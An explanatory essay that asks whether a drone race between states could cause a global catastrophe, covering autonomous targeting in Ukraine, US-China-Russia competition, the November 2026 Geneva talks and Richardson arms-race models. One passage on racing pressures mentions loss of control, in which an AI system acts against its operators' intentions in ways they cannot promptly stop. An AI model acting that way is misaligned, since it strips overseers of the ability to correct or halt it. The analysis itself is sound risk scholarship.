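# Would a drone race between states lead to catastrophe?

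## The drone race, limited military AI and catastrophe defined

A military drone is an uncrewed vehicle, most often a small aircraft, that armed forces use for reconnaissance or attack. Either a person or software may steer it. The war in Ukraine has turned cheap attack drones into one of the main weapons of land combat, and larger powers are reorganising their forces around them. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The previous new US command was Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Engineers keep moving tasks from the pilot to the software, and in a few weapons the software may already choose what to hit.

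People disagree about whether a drone race between states could end in a global catastrophe, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they use "autonomous", "race" and "catastrophe" to mean different things.

### From a pilot's hands to the weapon's own choice

The simplest attack drone is a remote-controlled bomb. An FPV ("first-person view") drone sends live video to a pilot, who steers it into the target. A photograph in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) shows two Ukrainian soldiers piloting one together at Chasiv Yar in January 2025, where their unit was attacking Russian positions. The pilot controls the drone by radio and loses it if a jammer cuts the link.

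Software for last-mile targeting gets around jamming by guiding the drone through only the last stretch of its flight. While the video link still works, the pilot clicks on an object on the screen, such as a bunker, and the software tracks it and flies the drone into it even after the link fails. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes an add-on module for this that costs roughly $70, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, which compares the basic technique to focus tracking in a good camera.

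Even so, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, found that such software raised the rate of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, citing her study, reports that the software flies the final 100 to 1,000 metres. Breaking Defense quotes her as saying that pilots now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That is consistent with the earlier success rate, since at 10–20% a hit takes five to ten drones on average. But a person still picks the target. Bondar concluded in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that Ukraine's AI-assisted systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves.

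An autonomous weapon goes further, selecting and attacking targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The Russian V2U may be an example. It is a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that can search an area before it dives. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence directorate believes the V2U can search for and select targets with AI. Its first known use in combat was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, says that in May 2025 seven of them formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then attacked vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market.

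These claims are open to question because they come from one side in a war. The V2U can also be flown manually over a mobile-phone link, so a witness on the ground could hardly tell whether the software or a pilot chose the target. An analyst in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said that on the Russian side an operator still has to choose the target before the drone pursues it. If that is true of the V2U as well, it belongs with the last-mile drones. If the Ukrainian account is right instead, the market attack suggests that the V2U chooses its targets badly. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the vision software on Ukraine's drones could tell a tank from a human, but that nobody had worked out how to tell a soldier from a civilian.

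Officials often describe these steps by the person's role. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only what a person has selected, as in last-mile targeting. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody supervises the attack. These categories come from US policy, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, adds that states have no agreed international definition. States party to the CCW, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have discussed the subject since 2014, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two years to draft an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding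 and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) makes clear that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons with a supervising operator. These weapons still select their own targets, even though the operator can interrupt them.

### What counts as a race, and what counts as limited

In a drone race, rival states build up their armed drones and make them more autonomous in response to one another. Two states that both buy drones are not necessarily racing. An army that orders quadcopters because it has run short of artillery shells, for example, is not responding to a rival's drone programme, even if it is arming quickly.

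It is hard to show that one state's buildup is a response to another's. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors choose to do so. But Hegseth justified the new command by citing the pace of war and the spread of cheap precision strike, which suggest a response to a changing battlefield more than to any one rival. The number of drones and their autonomy can also grow separately. For example, a state could triple its stock of piloted drones and leave every choice of target to the pilots.

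Limited military use of AI means using AI for logistics, intelligence, planning, target suggestions or narrow defensive tasks, while people decide on attacks. In an early example, US forces used a program called DART to plan and schedule logistics during the first Gulf War. The Pentagon's research agency claimed that this one program had paid back 30 years of investment in AI, according to *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023).

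Ship defence guns are autonomous weapons, but their use counts as limited because their task is narrow and defensive. Dozens of countries protect their naval vessels with close-in weapon systems, last-resort cannons that shoot down incoming missiles. These have been in service for decades, and Maas and colleagues class them as fully autonomous. Yet each gun stays on its ship and fires at missiles, and nobody sends it out to look for people. An earlier version of the Pentagon's rules drew a similar boundary. It allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed platforms and bases against sudden or massed attack, but not to select humans as targets.

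Autonomy also depends on orders as much as on engineering. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril could plausibly run a whole mission with a human only supervising, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. A new standing order could move such a drone from one category to the other, and a rival would see no difference from outside. Even after a strike, it can be unclear whether a drone acted autonomously. A 2021 UN report on Libya led some analysts to conclude that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked retreating forces with full autonomy, but its manufacturer disputes this.

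A decision-support system analyses information and recommends targets or actions to a human commander, but does not control weapons itself. It may still shape far more killing than a single attack drone, which makes one strike, because it can supply targets to aircraft, missiles and artillery all at once. In the Iran war, according to Just Security, AI has been automating or advising on steps before and after the aiming and firing of weapons. Such use remains "limited" as long as people decide on the attacks, however many people those attacks kill.

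### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least one million people within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. They chose one million as a working threshold and admit that any threshold is open to challenge. They quote an influential earlier definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic, under which 10,000 deaths might not qualify but 10 million deaths, or $10 trillion in economic losses, would.

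Both definitions exclude events that kill hundreds of thousands of people. The atomic bombs killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki, together about a fifth of the lower threshold of a million deaths. A war that killed 300,000 people a year for three years would also fall short of it. Two million deaths in a single region would meet the number that Maas and colleagues set, but not their requirement that several regions be affected. That toll would also be far below Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for deaths, although the war might still meet their threshold for economic damage.

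So a person can consistently expect a drone race to kill hundreds of thousands and still say it is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues observe that military AI is unusually prone to such borderline cases because its plausible death tolls cluster around the threshold instead of far above it. However, the phrase "directly connected events" broadens the definition. If a clash between drones set off a nuclear war, the whole chain would count as one catastrophe, however few people the drones themselves had killed.

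### The two positions

On the first view, a drone race is probable but unlikely to lead to catastrophe. States want drones because they are cheap and spare their own soldiers. But a state that wishes to kill on a vast scale already has better means of doing so, and arsenals of lethal drones would have to grow enormously to compete. Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly, and accidents with early systems can make them less enthusiastic. Some of the effects might even be good. The US government argued in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. The best scholarly support for this view comes from Maas and colleagues, who conclude that swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another, are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term. However, they limit this conclusion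 to present political, economic and technological conditions, and they consider the combination of AI with nuclear weapons significantly more dangerous.

People who hold the opposing view expect the same build-up to have much worse results. They argue that cheap weapons that put no soldier at risk make it easier for a government to start a fight. Once both sides field autonomous weapons, each side needs its own to be fast and hard for the enemy to predict, which also makes them hard for their operators to restrain. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist whose argument Maas and colleagues discuss, adds that massed anti-personnel drones could cause destruction on the scale of Hiroshima for less money than a nuclear strike, and that such attacks could then grow larger. People who hold this view can oppose the race without thinking that catastrophe is the most likely outcome, because they consider a modest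 probability of millions of deaths reason enough.

### Three routes from a race to a catastrophe

Drones could cause a catastrophe by killing people directly. A state would need to build lethal drones in huge numbers, carry them within range of their victims, get them past the defences and then choose to use them against people in several parts of the world. If any of these steps failed, the death toll would be limited. Fewer drones would be needed if they carried chemical or biological agents, but the agents would then cause most of the deaths, and Maas and colleagues leave the size of that risk open.

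A second route is escalation, the growth of a conflict in violence, scope or type of weapon, up to nuclear use. Even a few drones could be enough if they set off a clash between great powers that would otherwise not have happened, or pushed an existing clash past the point where leaders can stop it. Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI in, around or against nuclear weapons could make nuclear escalation more likely. Most of that danger lies in nuclear command, though, and is relevant to a drone race only to the extent that the race leads states to bring AI into that command or gives them more occasions to fear a nuclear attack.

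The remaining route to catastrophe is the reckless deployment of dangerous AI. Making a system safer often means giving up some speed or capability (the safety-performance trade-off), and a state that fears falling behind has a reason to put speed and capability first. The result could be loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop. According to the Congressional Research Service, US developers must test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve the covered systems before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence may waive the senior review in case of "urgent military need". A race would create many such needs, and so more pressure to skip the review. It could also push a government to rush AI into cyber operations or command, so the worst failure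 might not involve drones.

The alternative to a drone race is limited use of military AI, which has dangers of its own. Maas and colleagues judge that even AI in intelligence or logistics might lead indirectly to a catastrophe. All three routes therefore count against a drone race only to the extent that the race makes catastrophe more likely than limited use alone would. For example, if two nuclear powers would install the same faulty warning software in either case, that software adds nothing to the case against the race, unless the race leads them to install it earlier or leaves commanders too little time to question its warnings.

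Even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war could outweigh the lives saved by using drones. Suppose drones replaced soldiers in a war and saved 50,000 lives, but also raised the chance of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people. The added expected deaths would exceed the lives saved if that chance rose by more than 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000. Nobody can measure the probability of nuclear war that precisely, so this calculation cannot settle the argument for either side. But it helps explain why two people who agree that a catastrophe is unlikely may still disagree about whether the race is worth running.

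## Is there a drone race? Spending, fielding and the Geneva talks

In September 2025 Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, told the UN General Assembly that the world was living through the most destructive arms race in history, because it included AI. Both sides of the debate over catastrophe assume something similar. States are in a drone race if each would build fewer drones, or build them later, were its rival to stop. Large arsenals alone are not enough to show this.

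### A parade in Beijing and a factory in Ohio

The clearest case of one state answering another began at a military parade in Beijing, also in September 2025. China displayed several models of drone that can fly into battle alongside fighter jets, in front of Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, a New York Times article of April 2026 by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, reports that the display alarmed Washington. Pentagon officials concluded that the American combat drone programme lagged behind China's, and they thought Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones. They pushed American companies to hurry, and in March 2026 Anduril began making a similar self-flying drone at a plant outside Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. A defence official told the reporters that the early start was part of an effort to close the gap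 with China.

This looks like a race, but the parade can explain only part of it. Anduril probably had its production schedule before the parade, because designing a combat aircraft and equipping a factory for it takes longer than the six months between September and March. Without the parade, the United States would very likely still have built this drone, a few months later. China's programme may have been a reason for starting the American one, but the parade came too late to have been a reason.

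The evidence also comes from interested parties. The officials spoke anonymously, and their department can expect more money if Congress believes there is a gap. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, told the reporters that Russia, China and the United States are all building AI weapons as a deterrent, but he sells such weapons. A parade also doesn't show how many of the drones are in service or how well their software flies them. Frenkel and colleagues concede that it is unclear which country leads, because many programmes are still in development and governments keep the budgets secret. Intelligence officials told them that American, Chinese and Russian operatives watch one another's factories, displays and arms deals to work out what the others are doing. States that watch each other this closely are probably ready to respond to each other, but they may be acting on guesses.

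There is less evidence that China is responding to the United States. A longer version of the same article, The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction*, describes a 2016 air show in Zhuhai at which a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison and an animated film showed them destroying a missile launcher. Beijing has since pushed commercial technology companies into defence work under a policy called "civil-military fusion", and some researchers think it spends about as much on military AI as the United States does. All this is as consistent with a government that simply wants the technology as with one that is racing. To tell which is true, one would need to see whether China speeds up and slows down when the United States does, and nobody outside the two governments has the figures.

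Russia also began planning for autonomous weapons long before the Beijing parade, and before the weapons it is now supposed to be responding to existed. In 2014 its military planners set a goal of making 30% of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. That was well before Russia could build such weapons. When it tested an uncrewed armoured vehicle in Syria four years later, the vehicle lost its signal and missed its targets.

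### Drones bought for a war

Russia and Ukraine constantly respond to each other, but their purchases are hard to interpret because they are at war. According to The Indian Express, Ukraine turned to hobbyists' racing drones and remote-controlled boats because Russia had more guns, money and soldiers. Both armies also lose drones every day and have to replace them. Ukraine would want as many drones as it could get even if Russia had none, because it would still have to stop Russian infantry and vehicles.

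With autonomy, by contrast, each side does react to what the other builds. Russian crews at first flew the Lancet, a loitering munition, by hand, and its makers later added autonomous targeting. US officials told Frenkel and colleagues that Russia is now building Lancets that can circle and pick their own targets. Ukraine's last-mile software exists largely because Russian jammers cut the link to the pilot. Engineers in both countries are trying to beat the enemy's defences as much as to match its drones. This still counts as a race, but part of the pressure to add autonomy comes from the fighting and might ease with a ceasefire.

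However, states will keep applying the lessons of the war after a ceasefire. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, called the war "a laboratory for the world". India, Israel and Iran are investing in military AI, and countries such as Turkey and Pakistan can now develop weapons that only a few states could have built before. France, Germany, Britain and Poland are rearming partly because of the threat from Russia and partly because they doubt the Trump administration's commitment to NATO. Much of this build-up is therefore the spread of a cheap and useful weapon, and it would continue even if the great powers stopped reacting to each other.

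### Is it only a competition in adoption?

Paul Scharre accepts that states are competing but disputes that this is an arms race in spending. He led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons and is now vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. According to the summary of his October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, a podcast host, he puts AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget and calls the contest with China an "adoption competition", meaning a contest over whose armed forces can learn to use the technology. In the interview itself he argues that in most military revolutions, working out how to use a technology matters more than getting it first or even having the best version, as with tanks and aeroplanes. Armed forces also resist new ways of fighting, as the cavalry resisted the tank.

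His figure is about right. The Pentagon's latest budget as of April 2026 requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems, according to Frenkel and colleagues. That is roughly 1.3% of the US defence budget of about $1 trillion. Spending on autonomous systems does not match spending on AI exactly, because software that reads satellite images is AI but not an autonomous weapon, and an uncrewed boat may contain very little AI. Total AI spending is also hard to establish because the Pentagon spreads it over many programmes. Even so, a government that spends 98 or 99% of its defence budget on other things is not straining to outspend a rival in AI.

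But a small share of the budget is weak evidence against a drone race, because drones are cheap. At an assumed price of $1,000 each, a tenth of that $13 billion would buy 1.3 million drones. Adding autonomy can cost even less. The Ukrainian module for last-mile targeting costs roughly $70, so fitting it to a million drones would cost $70 million, about half a percent of the Pentagon's request. Better software would cost more to develop, but copying it to another drone costs almost nothing. Two states could therefore compete intensely to make their drones more autonomous with little change in their budgets.

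Scharre denies that states are racing to spend, but he fears they could be drawn into an "arms race in speed", in which armed forces hand decisions to machines because their enemies have done so. He cites Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors turned to machines that decided faster but badly. Commanders might then automate decisions they would have preferred to keep, as traders did when their rivals' computers began buying and selling in milliseconds. Scharre expects this to take decades.

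He also points out that software makes a rival's strength harder to judge. A government can count enemy ships and aircraft, but without fighting it cannot easily find out whether its swarming software is better than the enemy's. This uncertainty could encourage a race, because a cautious planner who cannot see the rival's software may assume that it is good. It could also leave a government complacent about software it has never seen in action.

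Recent American decisions fit the idea of a competition in adoption fairly well. In January 2026 Hegseth, the defence secretary, directed every branch of the armed forces to adopt AI and said they needed to "accelerate like hell". The new Autonomous Warfare Command is also mainly a change in organisation. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, but Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, an essay from a charity that funds work on catastrophic risks, dates the news of its establishment to April 2026, which may be when the plan became known. Either way, the command came after the Beijing parade, but the reasons Hegseth gave for it would have applied without the parade. The four-star officer who runs the command will also have reasons to ask for more drones every year, whatever China does.

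Horowitz goes further than Scharre and doubts that "arms race" is the right idea. He compares AI to electricity, which also changed armed forces, though nobody spoke of an electricity arms race. Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to bring AI into military intelligence, supports his view. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who helped create it in 2017, told the reporters that the armed forces were collecting more drone footage, satellite images and intercepted signals than anyone could make sense of. They needed AI to analyse this material whether or not China had any AI.

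The comparison with electricity works less well for armed drones, because electricity has many uses, most of them peaceful, while an attack drone is built only to attack. The United States would probably have used AI to analyze drone footage even without rivals, and limited military use of AI will probably keep growing with or without a race. Having a rival matters more to the decision to build autonomous combat aircraft, since a large part of their purpose is to fight the rival's aircraft.

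There is probably a drone race, but it explains less of the build-up than the word "race" suggests. The United States has hurried at least one programme because of China, and Russia and Ukraine are making their drones more autonomous to overcome each other's defences. A war, an unreliable ally or the usefulness of the technology is enough to explain most of the other recorded purchases. If that is right, ending the rivalry between the great powers would slow the build-up and might keep people in control of more attacks, but it would not stop armies from buying drones.

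It is unclear how many fully autonomous weapons are already in use. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in some conflict zones, though not widely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that experts told the German news agency DPA there was no evidence yet of such weapons in use. An AFP report in The Times of Israel, *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, mentions Russian drones that reportedly carried out deadly, fully autonomous attacks. None of these accounts describes such weapons as common, so states probably still have some time to agree on limits before most armies depend on them.

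### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The states party to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for their five-yearly review conference, and finished early on the 21st. They had a text to work from because in 2023 they had asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, and a year later the number had passed 70. The experts then reached consensus on the elements, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

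That consensus required dropping a provision under which a human would verify targets. American and Russian diplomats had it removed, 1news.az's *UN conference fails to agree on ban on "killer robots"* reports, citing The Washington Post. It was one of the most important provisions in the draft for anyone worried about weapons that select their own targets.

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states begin negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a blog post relaying a Guardian report, describes an Ireland-led plan that may be the same proposal. Under that plan, experts would have negotiated for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and delivered a draft protocol that year. Human Rights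 Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, also urged speed, calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Along with Russia and Israel, it opposed binding rules, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. That law already requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, whatever the weapon. The Red Cross replies that the law does not adequately address the particular risks of autonomous weapons. A person who activates one may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, and so may struggle to make the judgements the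 law requires.

Two proposals fell between these positions. The conference chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, and Britain, Germany and France suggested negotiating an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. France and Germany had also joined a call by 50 states in October for a strict negotiating mandate, so they wanted a firm timetable more than a particular legal form.

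Russia held up the conference on its first day by refusing to adopt the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end of each session. No other state supported the demand. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that Russia wanted to keep the European Union, one of the observers, from denouncing the war in Ukraine. The dispute had little to do with autonomous weapons, but because the CCW decides by consensus, such disputes can still delay rules on them.

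By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. They did not get a mandate to negotiate one. Conference president Julien Thöni told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. States agreed in the final text to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The group of experts will develop it and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. Thöni expects the group to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

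The experts' task is now to produce the instrument itself, rather than only to formulate elements of it, so Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, is right that a binding treaty remains possible. But any state can still block the text or its legal force, and the states that opposed a binding treaty in November will have the same veto in 2028. The mandate doesn't restrict any weapons in the meantime, so the experts could spend two years on a careful text while the Lancet and its successors go into mass production.

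### What the votes add

Opponents of binding rules are a small minority in the UN General Assembly and have no veto there. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. Such resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for one without giving up any drones.

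The number of votes in favour has stayed at about the same high level for years. In November 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The resolution listed "the risk of an emerging arms race" among its concerns, which describes a race as a danger still taking shape. The full Assembly then voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In 2024 it had voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Committee votes are not quite comparable with votes of the full Assembly.

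The United States was not among the three opponents in 2024, but by October 2026 it was among the five. It also changed its position on a separate resolution about military uses of AI, which it supported in 2024 and opposed in 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it objected that the AI resolution might lead to a global system of governance. The American change on the first resolution matters more for the prospects of restraint than the 163 votes in favour, because the United States is one of the countries whose drones a treaty would have to limit.

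China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, considers deliberately ambiguous. China's stated support will remain untested as long as the United States and Russia refuse such an instrument.

A binding treaty that includes the main builders is therefore unlikely before 2028, and the consensus rule makes it doubtful even then. This supports the fear of a race, since a treaty is the most obvious way to restrain one. But a government can oppose a treaty without racing. It may dislike international rules in general, as the American explanation suggests, or want to keep a weapon it has no plans to use. A treaty would also be hard to enforce against drones that need only a new order or a software update to attack by themselves.

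Restraint can also come from officers, suppliers and agreements between rivals. Scharre reports a strong belief among senior American officers that humans should stay in the loop, partly because they have seen AI get things wrong. Anthropic, a supplier, refused to let the Pentagon use its AI to kill without a human in the loop. Rivals can also agree on something narrower, as the United States and China did in 2024 when they pledged to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The pledge is not binding and does not cover drones, and Russia has made no such commitment. But the two countries at the centre of the supposed race made it, and it concerns the weapons that could do by far the most damage.

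## What models of arms races predict

States build drones partly in response to what their rivals build. This response may level off after a few years or keep escalating, but even escalation need not end in war. Researchers have modelled arms races mathematically, though mostly for other weapons, from battleships to AI more intelligent than any person. Their results apply to drones only to the extent that their assumptions do.

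### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he was serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model of an arms race covers two countries with arms x and y. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes it like this:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which one country's arms grow. In the top equation, ky is the country's reaction to its rival's stock. The term ax, which Richardson called "fatigue", is the drag from the country's own stock, since weapons cost money to keep and taxpayers tire of paying. The constant g, which he called "grievance", covers everything that would make the country arm even if its rival had no weapons.

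The two countries reach a stable balance if ab, the product of their restraint coefficients, is greater than kl, the product of their reaction coefficients. If two identical countries start from nothing, each with a grievance of 1, a restraint of 0.5 and a reaction of 0.4, their stocks stay equal. Each stock x then grows at 0.4x − 0.5x + 1, or 1 − 0.1x, a year, and growth stops when x reaches 10. Each country has about 6.3 after ten years and 8.6 after twenty. If the reaction is 0.6 instead, each stock grows at 1 + 0.1x a year, so the more they have, the faster they build. Each stock reaches about 17 after ten years, 64 after twenty and 191 after thirty, and it keeps growing without limit.

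A stable race can still produce a great many weapons. With a reaction of 0.49, the same two countries settle at 100 instead of 10. If they didn't react to each other at all, they would settle at 2, so four-fifths of the arms in the original example exist only because of the rivalry. Another pair of countries, with a grievance of 4 and a reaction of only 0.1, would also settle at 10, but they would still have 8 if they stopped reacting to each other. Recorded drone purchases look more like the second case, because most of them would probably have happened without a race.

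Nobody could tell the two pairs apart by counting their weapons. Smith describes a similar difficulty with arms races that are still growing. Richardson took the exponential growth in military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914 as support for his model. But spending can also grow exponentially because of an arms industry's influence at home, or because both countries are responding to a third.

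The condition ab > kl means that one calm country can stabilise a race with an excitable one. Suppose one country's reaction is 0.6 and its rival's is 0.4, with everything else as before. The race is barely stable, and the two countries settle at 110 and 90. If the calmer country halves its reaction to 0.2, they settle at about 8.5 and 5.4. So if China hardly reacts to American drones, American alarm alone cannot produce a runaway race between the two.

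Adding a third country can make a stable arms race unstable. If three countries each react to each of the other two at 0.4, each has a combined reaction of 0.8 against a cost of 0.5, and their arms grow without limit, although any two of them alone would have settled at 10. Smith mentions this possibility as one of the ways the simple model fails. It could apply to the United States, China and Russia if each responds to the other two's combined drones, rather than only to those of its strongest rival.

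In Richardson's model, drones both weaken and strengthen the restraint that cost puts on an arms race. Their low price weakens it, and in the first example the balance disappears once the number for cost falls from 0.5 to 0.4. But drones stop being useful when the enemy learns to jam them or newer ones make them obsolete, so a country has to keep buying just to maintain its strength, which acts as a further restraint.

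The equations fit autonomy less well than they fit numbers of drones, because software costs so little to copy. Smith reports an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that military technologies with increasing returns, where spending more makes each further gain cheaper, undermine Richardson's whole approach. There may then be several points of balance, some with many arms and some with few, and an arms-control agreement might move both countries from one with many to one with few. If so, an agreement on autonomy could be more useful than Richardson's equations suggest. Autonomy also has a limit, unlike the size of a stockpile, because once the software chooses every target, a commander has no more targeting decisions to hand over.

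Procurement takes time, so a recent version of the model has each country respond to the arms that existed some time ago. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) prove that an otherwise stable balance becomes unstable if this delay exceeds a threshold, which is a third of what an earlier researcher had calculated. For the two countries that settle at 10, their formula gives a threshold of about 1.75 years. With a longer delay, the country that is behind keeps building after it has caught up, its rival then does the same, and the swings in their arms levels get larger.

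They conclude that past this point "peace is impossible, even if both sides desire it". That is too strong. Their proof concerns a balance of arms, and two countries can be at peace while their arsenals swing up and down. The result also depends on each government reacting late to its own stock as well as to its rival's. If a government could respond at once to its own stock and only saw its rival's late, then no delay, however long, would upset a balance with ab greater than kl. Real governments are somewhere in between, since they know what they own but take time to cut a budget. In any case factories can turn out small drones much faster than shipyards can build battleships, so by this reasoning drones should make a balance easier to keep. (Faria and Martynyuk introduce the subject with hypersonic weapons and other things that leave leaders little time in a crisis, but their delay is the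 time it takes to arm.)

None of these versions predicts a war. In the runaway example, each country has 191 units after thirty years, and no war has occurred. Smith quotes three scholars who point out that "no decision to use force per se appears in the model". Richardson thought that exponential growth could lead to war, but in principle it could lead to bankruptcy, or a finance minister could stop it. He acknowledged this, writing that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Statisticians have tried to determine from the historical record whether real arms races tended to end in war.

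The equations don't fit military spending very well either. Smith finds only limited evidence that any pair of countries has followed them consistently over time. India and Pakistan seemed to do so from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern ended around the time both became nuclear powers. For drones, the model is most useful for identifying what to find out, especially how many each state would build if its rival stopped building them.

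### When cheap attackers reward striking first

In Richardson's model, countries react to each other's weapons regardless of what the weapons are for. In the security dilemma, governments consider the purpose but cannot be sure of it. A state buys weapons for its own protection, its neighbour fears an attack and buys some too, and both end up poorer and no safer. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the dilemma is milder if defending is easier than attacking, and if states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If both conditions hold, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming anybody, but if neither does, it has to buy weapons that make it look as if it is preparing to invade.

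States can't easily tell whether a rival's drones are meant for attack or defence, because the same quadcopter can drop a grenade on an invader or on a village across the border. Range gives some indication of their purpose. An army would struggle to use drones that fly only a few kilometres to conquer a country, but drones that can reach an airfield far behind the front are harder to justify as defensive.

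Whether drones make attacking easier is more complicated, partly because the phrase has two meanings. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) notes that Jervis used it both for the relative return on money spent on attack and defence and for the advantage of moving first. Cheap drones can make defence the better use of money and still reward whoever strikes first.

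After Ukraine smuggled drones close to major Russian air bases and attacked them, Schneier (2025), in *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack*, asked what would stop China from doing the same to American bases, or Pakistan to Indian ones. An airfield is a tempting target because it concentrates expensive aircraft that the enemy needs to hit back. Suppose a country would lose 40 units in a war if it destroyed the enemy's aircraft on the ground at the start, and 100 if the enemy destroyed its aircraft that way. If it waits, and the enemy attacks with probability p, its expected loss is 100p, so it does better to strike whenever it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40%. Each side knows the other can make the same calculation, which raises its estimate of that chance and could lead two governments that both want peace into a war.

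Concrete hangars and dispersed aircraft can reduce the incentive to strike first. If they meant that a state would lose 70 by striking first and 80 by being struck, neither side would gain from attacking unless it thought the chance of being attacked was above 87.5%. The incentive depends on the gap between going first and going second, which depends on how exposed the targets are and how quickly their owner can replace them. Cheaper drones put a surprise attack within reach of more states, but they don't change this incentive.

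Cheap drones favour denial, which means stopping an attack from succeeding, when the attacker has to come into the open. An invading army must move vehicles along roads and gather them before an assault, while a defender can scatter thousands of drones and their crews across cellars and barns. No opening strike could destroy them all, so neither side needs to rush to attack. A country that relied mainly on such drones would be hard to invade and would have little to fear from a surprise attack on its air bases. Most large powers will not be in this position for decades, because they own airfields and warships built on the assumption that any attacking force would be large and visible. Schneier's page calls for a massive investment in counter-drone systems, which would reduce the danger but take years to install.

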